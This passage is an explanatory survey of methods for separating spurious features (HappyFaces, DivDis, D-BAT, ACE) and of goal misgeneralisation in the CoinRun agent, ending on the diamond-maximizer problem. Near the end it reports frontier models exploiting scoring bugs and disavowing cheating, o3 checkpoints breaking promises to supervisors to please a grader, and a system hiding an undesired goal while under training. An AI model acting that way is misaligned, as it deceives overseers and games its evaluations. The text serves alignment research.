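Most work on generating candidates automatically has used image classifiers. Researchers take labelled pictures in which two features always agree, add unlabelled pictures in which the features sometimes conflict, and try to train two classifiers, one for each feature. Armstrong told AXRP that image classification has no special relevance to the problem. He started there because he thought the theory had got far enough to need some practical results.

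### Happy faces

Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked on concept extrapolation, released a test of this kind called HappyFaces. Every image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier that sorts images by expression and another that sorts them by word, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows.

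An ordinary neural network trained on the labelled images would probably classify them by the word, which is more prominent than the expression. It would call an unsmiling face happy if "HAPPY" was written on it. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the post that introduced the dataset, calls this potential wireheading if the designers wanted the classifier to recognise emotions. But if they wanted it to read text, it would be right. Every labelled image fits both aims equally well, which makes this a complete spurious correlation.

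The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which word and expression conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because few images can help the algorithm separate the two features. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression. A score of 75% is little evidence that a method has separated the features, since two copies of a perfect word classifier would get 100% on words and 50% on expressions. The best method in Aligned AI's first comparison scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. The company ultimately wanted a method that could separate the features using a single conflicting image.

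Rules besides word and expression fit the labels. One classifier could call an image happy only if the face smiles and the word is "HAPPY", and another could call it happy if either is true. Like the word rule and the expression rule, these two rules agree on every labelled image and disagree on every image where the face and the word conflict. An algorithm that looks only for disagreement could therefore return this pair instead of the intended one.

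One reader of the post asked how to stop contestants from cutting each image in two and training one classifier on the face and the other on the text. The reply was that this would be cheating, because the contestants would be using their own knowledge of the features. Another reader pointed out that customers of a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed, and said that HappyFaces was a toy model of a tool that engineers could add to a deployed system to detect features diverging unexpectedly.

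### Doubled digits

On AXRP, Armstrong gave a simpler example. Images of a handwritten zero above another zero are labeled "zero", and images of a one above another one are labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero is also a feature, and a classifier could label every image correctly from that curve alone. The same is true of hundreds of other pieces of the digits.

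The unlabelled images determine which features the algorithm should treat as separate candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they show digits with the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, the useful candidates are the left and right halves. Pieces that always appear together don't need separate classifiers. Armstrong said he learned this from practical work on images, and that the unlabelled data, or an agent's world model, can determine "what breaks".

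This lets an algorithm narrow down the possible continuations without first measuring how natural each one is, a step that Armstrong's definition of a natural refactoring required. It still requires human judgement. Armstrong said that deciding HappyFaces contains only two relevant features is a human judgement, and somebody has to decide which unlabelled images to collect.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made the same idea precise. They start with all the classifiers that do almost perfectly on the labelled data, and then treat two of them, f and g, as the same candidate if

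f(x) = g(x), for every unlabelled input x

An infinite space of classifiers reduces to a finite list of ways to label a fixed set of images. The drawback is that two classifiers that differ only on images outside that set count as the same, even if those images might matter later.

### DivDis: heads that answer independently

Lee and colleagues built an algorithm called DivDis on this idea. One of their motivating examples is a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place. A classifier trained on those X-rays can learn to detect the drain and then do badly on untreated patients, who are the ones it is meant for.

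DivDis uses one neural network that splits at the end into several heads. The heads share the part of the network that extracts features from the image, but each makes its own prediction. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Take a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones.
2. Train every head to give the right answers on the labelled images. The loss here, L_xent, is the usual one for classifiers, and it is high when a head gives the correct label a low probability. (A loss is a number that training tries to reduce.)
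3. On the unlabelled images, penalise each pair of heads for how much one head's answers reveal about the other's.
4. Penalise any head whose answers on the unlabelled images are in unexpected proportions. Without this optional penalty, a head could fit the labelled images and then give every unlabelled image the same answer.

The penalty in the third step is the mutual information between heads i and j:

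L_MI(i, j) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

On the left of the double bar is how often the heads give each combination of answers, and on the right is how often they would do so if they answered independently. D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero only when they are the same. The fourth step uses the same measure to compare a head's answers with an expected distribution, p(y), which gives L_reg(i) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ). The total loss is

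Σ L_xent + λ₁ Σ L_MI + λ₂ Σ L_reg

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the engineer chooses.

Lee and colleagues decided against rewarding the heads for disagreeing as much as possible, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another on the unlabelled images relies on exactly the same features. Independent heads agree about as often as chance would predict. Favouring independence also deals with the odd pair of rules in HappyFaces, at least when the four combinations are equally common. The word then doesn't help predict the expression, so the intended pair has no penalty. But any image that satisfies the "both" rule also satisfies the "either" rule, so those two are not independent and are penalised.

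Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from land birds and the background usually matches the bird. They removed the mismatched images from the labelled data, so that every waterbird was on water and every land bird on land. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, against 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Independently trained networks differ little here, since both tend to learn whichever feature is easiest.

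### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, chose the simpler option. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate models one after another. The first model, h₁, learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way and usually picks up the easiest feature. The second, h₂, has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with h₁ on the unlabelled data. Its loss is the ordinary training loss plus α times the following penalty, added up over the unlabelled images:

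A(h₁, h₂) = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The sum inside the brackets is the probability that the two models' predictions would differ if each were sampled from its model's probabilities. If both models give the same class a probability of 90%, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7, but if they give 90% to opposite classes, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.2. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both models together, but found this unstable.

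They also proved, in a simplified setting, that if two features predict the label equally well and the first model uses one of them, the second will use the other. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the features occur in different combinations.

In one experiment, each of the ten digits had its own colour in the labelled images, but colours were random in the test images. Ordinary training got 12.3% of the test images right, about the same as guessing, while the better of the two D-BAT models got 90.2%. Another experiment paired handwritten zeros with photographs of cars, and ones with photographs of trucks. When the correct answer depended on the photograph, ordinary training scored 50.0% and D-BAT scored 73.3%. D-BAT's score fell to 58.0% when the unlabelled images paired the digits with frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. The choice of unlabelled images made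 hardly any difference in the coloured digit experiment.

### Why disagreeing everywhere is a mistake

Suppose the mix rate in HappyFaces is 10%, so the word and the expression match in 90% of the unlabelled images. On those images, a correct word classifier and a correct expression classifier agree, and D-BAT penalises them for it. If each is 99% sure of its answer, the penalty is about 3.9 for every image on which they agree and 0.02 for every image on which they disagree. The second model can reduce its loss by calling a smiling face marked "HAPPY" sad, if it can tell that the image isn't one of the labelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues say that D-BAT fails if it is easier to learn to distinguish the labelled data from the unlabelled data than to learn a second feature.

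*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is general. In this setting, a loss is a proper scoring rule if no other pair of classifiers gets a lower loss than the correct pair. D-BAT's disagreement loss is proper only if the mix rate is 100%, so that the features conflict in every unlabelled image. The mutual information loss in DivDis is proper only if the mix rate is exactly what chance would produce, which is 50% when both features are evenly balanced. At a mix rate of 10%, the correct pair of HappyFaces classifiers has a mutual information of about 0.37, more than half the maximum of 0.69, so training would push the heads away from the correct pair.

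An engineer can rarely count on either mix rate. If strange cases start to appear after a system is deployed, they will probably be a small share of its inputs, and nobody will know how small.

### ACE: disagreeing on a few images, with confidence

Daniels and colleagues propose a method called ACE. Like DivDis, it uses a network with a shared body, here with two heads. ACE requires the heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled images, and uses their predictions to choose which ones. The engineer guesses a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images that contain a conflict. Each training step then works as follows.

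1. Train both heads on a batch of labelled images in the usual way.
2. For each unlabelled image, calculate the probability that the first head says 0 and the second says 1, and also the probability of the reverse.
3. Rank the images by the first probability and select the top k, where k is the lower bound for that kind of conflict times the number of images, rounded down. Do the same for the second probability.
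4. Treat the selected disagreements as if they were correct labels, and train the heads to give those answers with more confidence.
5. Ignore all the other unlabelled images.

With a batch of 64 unlabelled images and a bound of 5% for each kind of conflict, ACE selects three images of each kind. The other 58 or so have no effect on the loss, whether the heads agree on them or not. In a slightly simplified form, the loss on an unlabelled image is

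−m₀₁ [log p₁(0) + log p₂(1)] − m₁₀ [log p₁(1) + log p₂(0)]

where m₀₁ is 1 if the image is among those selected for the first kind of conflict and 0 otherwise, and m₁₀ does the same for the second kind. For an image selected once, this loss is about 1.4 if both heads are undecided and about 0.02 if both are 99% sure of the required answers.

ACE starts with a bound of zero and raises it steadily during training. This helps a lot when the final bound is 50% and few images contain conflicts, but only a little when the bound is 10%.

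Daniels and colleagues prove that this loss is proper as long as neither bound exceeds the true share of its kind of conflict. This condition is much easier to meet than a requirement to know the exact mix rate. But they also point out that a proper loss can still be useless. Ordinary training, with no disagreement term, is proper because the correct pair fits the labels perfectly, but two copies of the word classifier fit them perfectly too. A bound that is too low has a similar weakness, since the heads can satisfy it by disagreeing on a few images, and training then stops pushing them to find more. A bound that is too high forces them to disagree on images where they should agree.

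Separate bounds for the two kinds of conflict also exclude the "both" and "either" rules, because any image that satisfies "both" also satisfies "either", so the heads could disagree in only one direction. But Daniels and colleagues used separate bounds only for datasets in which the two kinds were equally common. On the other datasets a combined bound worked better, and it allows this pair of rules. In their dataset of hair colour and gender, almost all the conflicting images show dark-haired women and very few show blond men. "Blond and female" differs from "blond", and "blond or female" from "female", only on the blond men, so the mistake would barely lower average accuracy.

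### Complete correlation: six datasets

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Conflicts in the unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Toy grid | Clusters of points in two opposite quadrants | Points in the other two quadrants |
| Clothes and digits | Tops with 0, bottoms with 1 | Tops with 1, bottoms with 0 |
| Vehicles and digits | Cars with 0, trucks with 1 | Cars with 1, trucks with 0 |
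| Waterbirds | Birds on matching backgrounds | Birds on the wrong background |
| Celebrity faces | Blond women, dark-haired men | Dark-haired women, blond men |
| Sentence pairs | Contradictions with words such as "not", other pairs without | Contradictions without such words, other pairs with them |

They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and ran ACE with two bounds, 10% and 50%. They scored each method on how well it learned both features, without treating either as correct. ACE did better than the older methods when its bound was below but fairly close to the true mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT were sensitive to changes in the mix rate, as expected from the proofs. On the last three datasets, which are more realistic, ACE with a bound of 50% did at least about as well as every other method on the worst combination of features.

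In an early test on language models, ACE detected faked measurements of success better than DivDis did, but not as well as the best specialised method.

Aligned AI has also tried ACE in a game-playing agent.

### Incomplete correlation: ordinary Waterbirds

In most real data, the features sometimes disagree, so Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds, where some of the labelled birds are on the wrong background. The heads received only the bird labels. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

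| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's clearest gain is on the background, which it learned to recognise with over 90% accuracy when using the higher bound, even though the bird labels sometimes disagreed with the background. For the worst combination of bird and background, its lead over DivDis is only about three points, which is within the variation between runs. ACE did much worse with the lower bound, so its advantage depends on choosing the bound well.

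D-BAT's score is probably not representative. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% for it on Waterbirds and found that it worked best with a disagreement weight between 0.0001 and 0.01. Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, which they had tuned on their own version of the dataset without test labels. That is fair to the extent that a user would also have to tune it without them. D-BAT also improved greatly, to 89.6%, when its heads received separate labels for bird and background, although such labels remove most of the problem.

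### Choosing a model without labels

Engineers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on labelled examples held back from training. This doesn't work when the spurious correlation is complete, because a classifier that has learned only the wrong feature gets every one of those examples right. Lee and colleagues had found that accuracy on held-back labelled data was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings, but they used the original Waterbirds dataset, which contains exceptions to the correlation. On the fully correlated datasets, Daniels and colleagues found that loss on the labelled data was no help in choosing settings for DivDis and was misleading for ACE, since the versions of ACE that did best on the labelled data tended to do worse on the test.

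They instead added the loss on held-out labelled images to the disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled ones. For ACE, this total was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy. This works because ACE's disagreement loss is low if the heads' predictions match a real division in the unlabelled images and high if the heads have been forced to impose a division that isn't there.

The same total can help choose the bound. As the bound increases, the loss should stay roughly level until the bound passes the true mix rate, then rise. An engineer can run ACE with many bounds and keep the highest one before the rise. This gave a strong signal on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on the photographs. But it takes many runs, and Daniels and colleagues set the cut-off using the true mix rates and test results, so they have not yet shown that it works on a dataset where neither is known.

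### More candidates do not help

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT under different conditions in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"). DivDis worked best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, the same rates that Daniels and colleagues later derived, and accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. ACE was designed to deal with this problem, but Benoit and colleagues found others that it doesn't obviously solve.

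The results depend on the kind of network and its pretraining (earlier training on other images). Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and the one that did best on a standard image test did badly on these. The right choice of network also depends on the unlabelled data. With one set of unlabelled images, a simple network trained with D-BAT scored 89.2% and a more complex one scored 56.7%. With another set and the same labelled images, the simple network scored 55.4% and the more complex one scored 77.0%.

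Training more heads, to make it more likely that one of them is right, didn't work. On the fully correlated Waterbirds, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the worst combination whether it used two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed close to 50%, and it got worse in a further test with up to 64 heads.

With two classes, 20 unlabelled images can be labelled in more than a million ways, and a flexible network can fit the labelled data along with any of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of n images can have 2n − 1 labellings such that no two agree on more than half of the images and none is right on more than half. So for 20 images, even 39 very different labellings could all be useless. When two heads are enough in practice, it is because the network already tends to learn features such as shapes and colours, and seldom learns arbitrary lists of images.

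That tendency is a kind of standard of naturalness that comes from the network. It works fairly well for distinguishing birds from backgrounds, but nobody has shown that it would work for a concept such as harm. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's heads can still learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) supports Armstrong's point about unlabelled data. It studies a related problem, in which a system learns from several environments and looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. If the misleading feature behaves the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right feature. A few environments that vary in this way can be more useful than many similar ones.

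Collecting varied examples takes effort, and Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues add in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) that training models to disagree on them takes a lot of computing power. One shortcut is to create the unfamiliar images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the images in each batch and trains several heads to agree on the sharp images and differ on the blurred ones. This can help a system notice that an image is unfamiliar, because any disagreement is enough for that purpose. It is less promising for finding rival meanings, because blurring a smiling face marked "HAPPY" doesn't produce a smiling face marked "SAD".

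### Who picks the winner

None of these algorithms can identify which candidate its designers wanted. In HappyFaces, the system shows a person an image on which the candidates disagree, and the person's label determines which classifier the system uses from then on. This is a much better use of the person's time than labelling unfamiliar images one by one.

DivDis has three ways to choose a head. The first is to get labels for the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, but in the experiment with cars, trucks and digits a single label was enough. The second is to label images chosen at random, which takes more labels because the heads agree on many of them. The third is for a person to look at a map of the parts of an image that each head relies on. One head in that experiment relied on the digit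 and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the classifier's purpose could choose between them without labelling anything new.

It matters that the questions come from a disagreement between candidates. A common alternative is to train one model and ask about the images it is least sure of. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that this fails under spurious correlation, because a model that has learned the wrong feature can be confident about exactly the images it gets wrong, so those images are never selected. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) goes further by looking for the cheapest intervention on which two causal models that fit the same observations would disagree.

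Benoit and colleagues assumed an oracle that always picks the best candidate classifier, so the failures they found came from not generating a good one. Asking a person to choose among the candidates cannot help if the right classifier is not among them.

### Steps of the search

These methods contribute most to the third step of a best-fit search, generating candidates, which neither Lewis nor Armstrong's formalism could do. They produce actual classifiers that fit the labels but disagree on other images, without anyone having to name the features first. They also handle ties well, by keeping both candidates until a person chooses between them.

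These methods use much less of the role, meaning what people believe about happiness, than best-fit reference does. They use only the labels and weight them all equally. A classifier that detects the written word fits the labels as perfectly as one that detects the facial expression, although many of people's beliefs about happiness would count against the word. Only the person asked to settle the ambiguity has that knowledge. The methods therefore score candidate classifiers on the labels, which every candidate fits, and on a few human answers.

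DivDis also has no minimum score for accepting a head. It returns whichever head gets the most of the requested labels right, even if that head gets most of them wrong. A very low score from the better head would be good evidence that both heads had learned something irrelevant.

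## The CoinRun agent: choosing between two goals that training could not separate

An agent that has learned the wrong feature acts on it, sometimes very competently, whereas a classifier with the same fault mislabels pictures. In 2023 Aligned AI tried ACE on the best-known example of such an agent, one that plays a simple video game called CoinRun.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In CoinRun the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the game so that in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test they put it somewhere random. The trained agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand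 end. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the coin, but in training, running to the right-hand end produced exactly the same reward.

This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it formally. Let R be the intended reward function, E the training environments and E′ the new ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π_R is a policy that earns as much of R as possible. An agent with policy π misgeneralises its goal if there is some other reward function R′ such that

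on E: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

on E′: π ≈ π_R′, but π ≉ π_R

In CoinRun, R pays 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ pays 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end.

Read literally, the definition is too broad. An agent that freezes in every new level also maximises some reward function, one that agrees with R in training and rewards standing still afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such cases informally, by saying that the agent continues to act capably. Langosco and colleagues test for this formally by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a mechanical rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability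 was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal, meaning that it could do well with a little extra training. If it isn't capable, it fails because it lacks the ability.

"Go right" is only a rough description of what the CoinRun agent learned. Its network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the part that chose actions had learned to move right, even past the wall where the other part predicted the most reward.

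### Paying for coins in unusual places

Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Including a few training levels that separate the two goals doesn't always help, however. If such levels make up 1% of training, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1% of the available reward, and ordinary training may stop there because it seldom finds the very best policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, therefore use a second algorithm to look for levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned in a level, minus what the agent earned. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so it is trained on more and more of those levels. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum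 comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but did not always prevent it.

Both remedies need a correct reward in levels where the goals conflict. Designers can easily supply one when the goal is a coin, but for a goal such as honour or happiness they would first have to decide the hard cases. Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent no reward information in the new levels.

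### One bit of feedback

Their standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The ACE agent also started on levels of this kind, then went through the following steps.

1. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. Each record contained the last two images of the game and a grey bar whose shade showed the agent's action.
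2. ACE compared these records with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two reward functions that fit the training data but differ on the new levels. One, R₀, turned out to pay for reaching the right-hand end. The other, R₁, paid for getting the coin.
3. A person could then look at two images, one that scored highly under each function, and pick the one that showed a real success. This answer is a single bit of information.
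4. With R₁ selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

The researchers also built a "prudent" agent, which never received the bit and maximised the average of R₀ and R₁. They tested every agent, along with a simple program that always moved or jumped right, on 50,000 further levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over always moving right |
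|---|---|---|
| Always moving right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Given the one bit | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The program that always moves right does so well because the coin is often in its path. The standard agent's small lead could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Armstrong and colleagues describe the final result as more than a fourfold improvement, which is true if we measure the lead over the simple program. The share of levels in which the coin was missed fell from about 41% to 28%.

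### What the average does

Each reward function gives a reward of 0 or 1, so the prudent agent scores 1 for achieving both goals and 0.5 for achieving either one alone. In the many CoinRun levels where it can achieve both, it doesn't have to work out which one its designers meant.

Even here, maximising the average can lead the agent to miss the coin. In the version Langosco and colleagues used, touching the coin ends the level. If the later experiment kept that rule, the prudent agent could achieve both goals only by going to the right-hand end first and then coming back for the coin. Suppose it is standing next to a coin halfway along. Taking the coin is worth 0.5. If it has a 90% chance of reaching the end, and from there a 50% chance of getting back to the coin, then carrying on is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.675. So it would carry on, and would get the coin only 45% of the time.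 This may partly explain why it did worse than the agent that had the extra bit.

Averaging is even less safe when the rewards can be larger, because a large enough gain under one hypothesis makes up for any loss under the other. If an action scores 10 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other, its average is 4.5, so the "prudent" agent takes it even if −1 stands for something its designers would never accept. Armstrong's earlier suggestion, to choose actions that do reasonably well on every natural refactoring, could rule out such an action.

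### Weaknesses of the experiment

ACE was proprietary in 2023, so outsiders could not check how it arrived at its hypotheses. Daniels and colleagues published their method of the same name in 2025.

The agent that received the bit also trained on the new levels, and the standard agent did not. A fairer comparison would have given the standard agent the same 100,000 steps on those levels, with a reward for going right. The extra practice was about a two-thousandth of the standard agent's original training. It may account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because more practice at going right would not teach an agent to go back for a coin it had passed. In one level, both agents jump over the coin and reach the wall, where the standard agent keeps jumping on the spot while the other goes back for the coin.

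Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained with the true reward would have done on the same levels. Without that figure, we can't tell how many of the remaining misses come from an imperfect estimate of the goal and how many from lava. They also don't report repeated training runs. With 50,000 test levels, random variation in the levels changes the result by only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but two agents trained in the same way can differ by much more.

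The most important limitation is that ACE produced only two hypotheses, and one of them was right. Choosing between two candidates takes only one bit of information, while choosing among eight would take three. The permeable wall had already shown that "go right" covers at least two goals. "Get the coin" could be just as ambiguous, since a reward for touching any small round object would also fit. The test levels could not reveal this because the coin's position changed but the coin was never replaced with something else.

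### Which goal an agent learns by default

Without a method such as ACE, the outcome depends on which feature the network learns most readily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such choices on a larger scale. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small random mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, 96 on one goal and then another, and 190 with a distracting object in the maze at some stage. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

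The agents mostly had consistent preferences between these objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result with the gem. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so neither supports a general rule about which feature agents follow. Even within the new study, agents trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while agents trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the walls were black too.

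Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds to most others. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, every value starts at 0, the target is 2, and all features are equally easy to learn:

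| Goals, in order | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the agent trains on a red diamond, it already values a red cross at 1 because the cross is red. Training on the red cross then needs to add only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Reversing the order changes how much the agent values crosses. The order makes no difference with a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no feature. The real agents followed the same pattern.

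Across all 298 agents, though, what an agent had trained on earlier mattered a good deal, and the order of the stages mattered much less. The full model's average prediction error was 0.151, on a scale where random guessing scored 0.368. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error only to 0.153, while ignoring everything before the last stage raised it to 0.204. These results come from one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each agent.

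### Would a capable AI need any of this?

One commenter on the announcement of the CoinRun results argued that any AI worth worrying about would solve this problem itself. To do science, an AI must be able to notice when its evidence fits two hypotheses and find a way to test them. When such an AI first saw a coin in the middle of a level, it would realise that its goal could be either the coin or the right-hand end. It would then try both, or ask someone. An AI that couldn't do this couldn't do science, so it could do little to improve itself and would be much less dangerous.

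The CoinRun agent could not have found the right hypothesis by reflecting on its own uncertainty, because it had apparently never learned to represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure. This helped, but the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better. To find out why, they trained a separate system on the test levels to decide when to ask. When this system received the game's images, it asked 11.4% of the time if a coin was present and never if it was absent. When it received only the agent's internal representation of those images, it asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without.

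The commenter could accept all this, since the claim was about much more capable systems, which would probably generate both hypotheses without help. But trying both would not reveal which goal was intended in the unrewarded levels, where neither the coin nor the wall gives a reward. By experimenting, an AI can learn what happens when it touches a coin, but not what its designers wanted, unless the experiments give it evidence about the designers.

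Even an AI that found out what its designers wanted might not do it. An agent that has come to pursue the right-hand end could learn that its designers meant the coin, but this would affect its choices only if it already aimed to do what they meant. The objection works for an AI that is trying to discover and satisfy human wishes, but training an AI to do that is the original problem. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that pursues an undesired goal and knows that it will be penalised if this shows. In training, it behaves just like a system with the intended goal.

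There is now some evidence that the two can separate. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes systems that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, these systems disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this more directly on OpenAI's language model o3. They took copies saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained each one further on invented documents. In one version, the documents implied that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task. In the other version, the two preferences were swapped. The model then faced tasks that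 it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy therefore mostly acted in line with the grader's preference in both versions, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit.

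These copies answer the objection by showing that a model can have information about its developers' wishes and act on something else. They had no safety training, so we can't infer from them what the released model would do.

### The search with an agent in place of a classifier

The CoinRun experiment generates candidate goals. When two tie, the agent can pursue both, or a person can choose.

The role is as limited as in the image experiments, with rewarded situations in place of labels. Even a person who has never played CoinRun would guess that the goal is to get the coin, because people know what coins are for in games. The agent receives that knowledge only as a choice between two pictures. The choice also has no "neither" option, so if both hypotheses had been wrong, the agent would still have trained on one of them.

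## Diamonds: keeping a goal fixed when the theory of matter changes

In CoinRun, the coin and the wall were both on the screen, and the only question was which one mattered. Ontology identification deals with a different failure, in which the designers state exactly what they want in terms of objects in the AI's model, and the AI then adopts a model that lacks those objects.

The standard example is an imaginary AI that makes diamonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment that LessWrong now hosts, poses the problem of writing a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given a large enough computer. The exercise removes most of what makes human goals hard to specify, so that researchers can study the difficulty that remains.

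### A simple goal for an idealised machine

Diamond has a short physical definition, whereas a definition of happiness would need a long list of conditions, and people would argue over most of them. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The AI's utility function, a rule that scores whole histories of the universe, adds up the time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

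If diamond is defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, then neopentane, a gas at room temperature, contains some "diamond", because each molecule has one such atom at its centre. But only one in five of its carbon atoms counts, while nearly every atom in a diamond crystal does, so the AI would gain nothing by making neopentane instead. By Arbital's standard, any precise definition is acceptable as long as whatever scores highest is something people would recognise as diamond.

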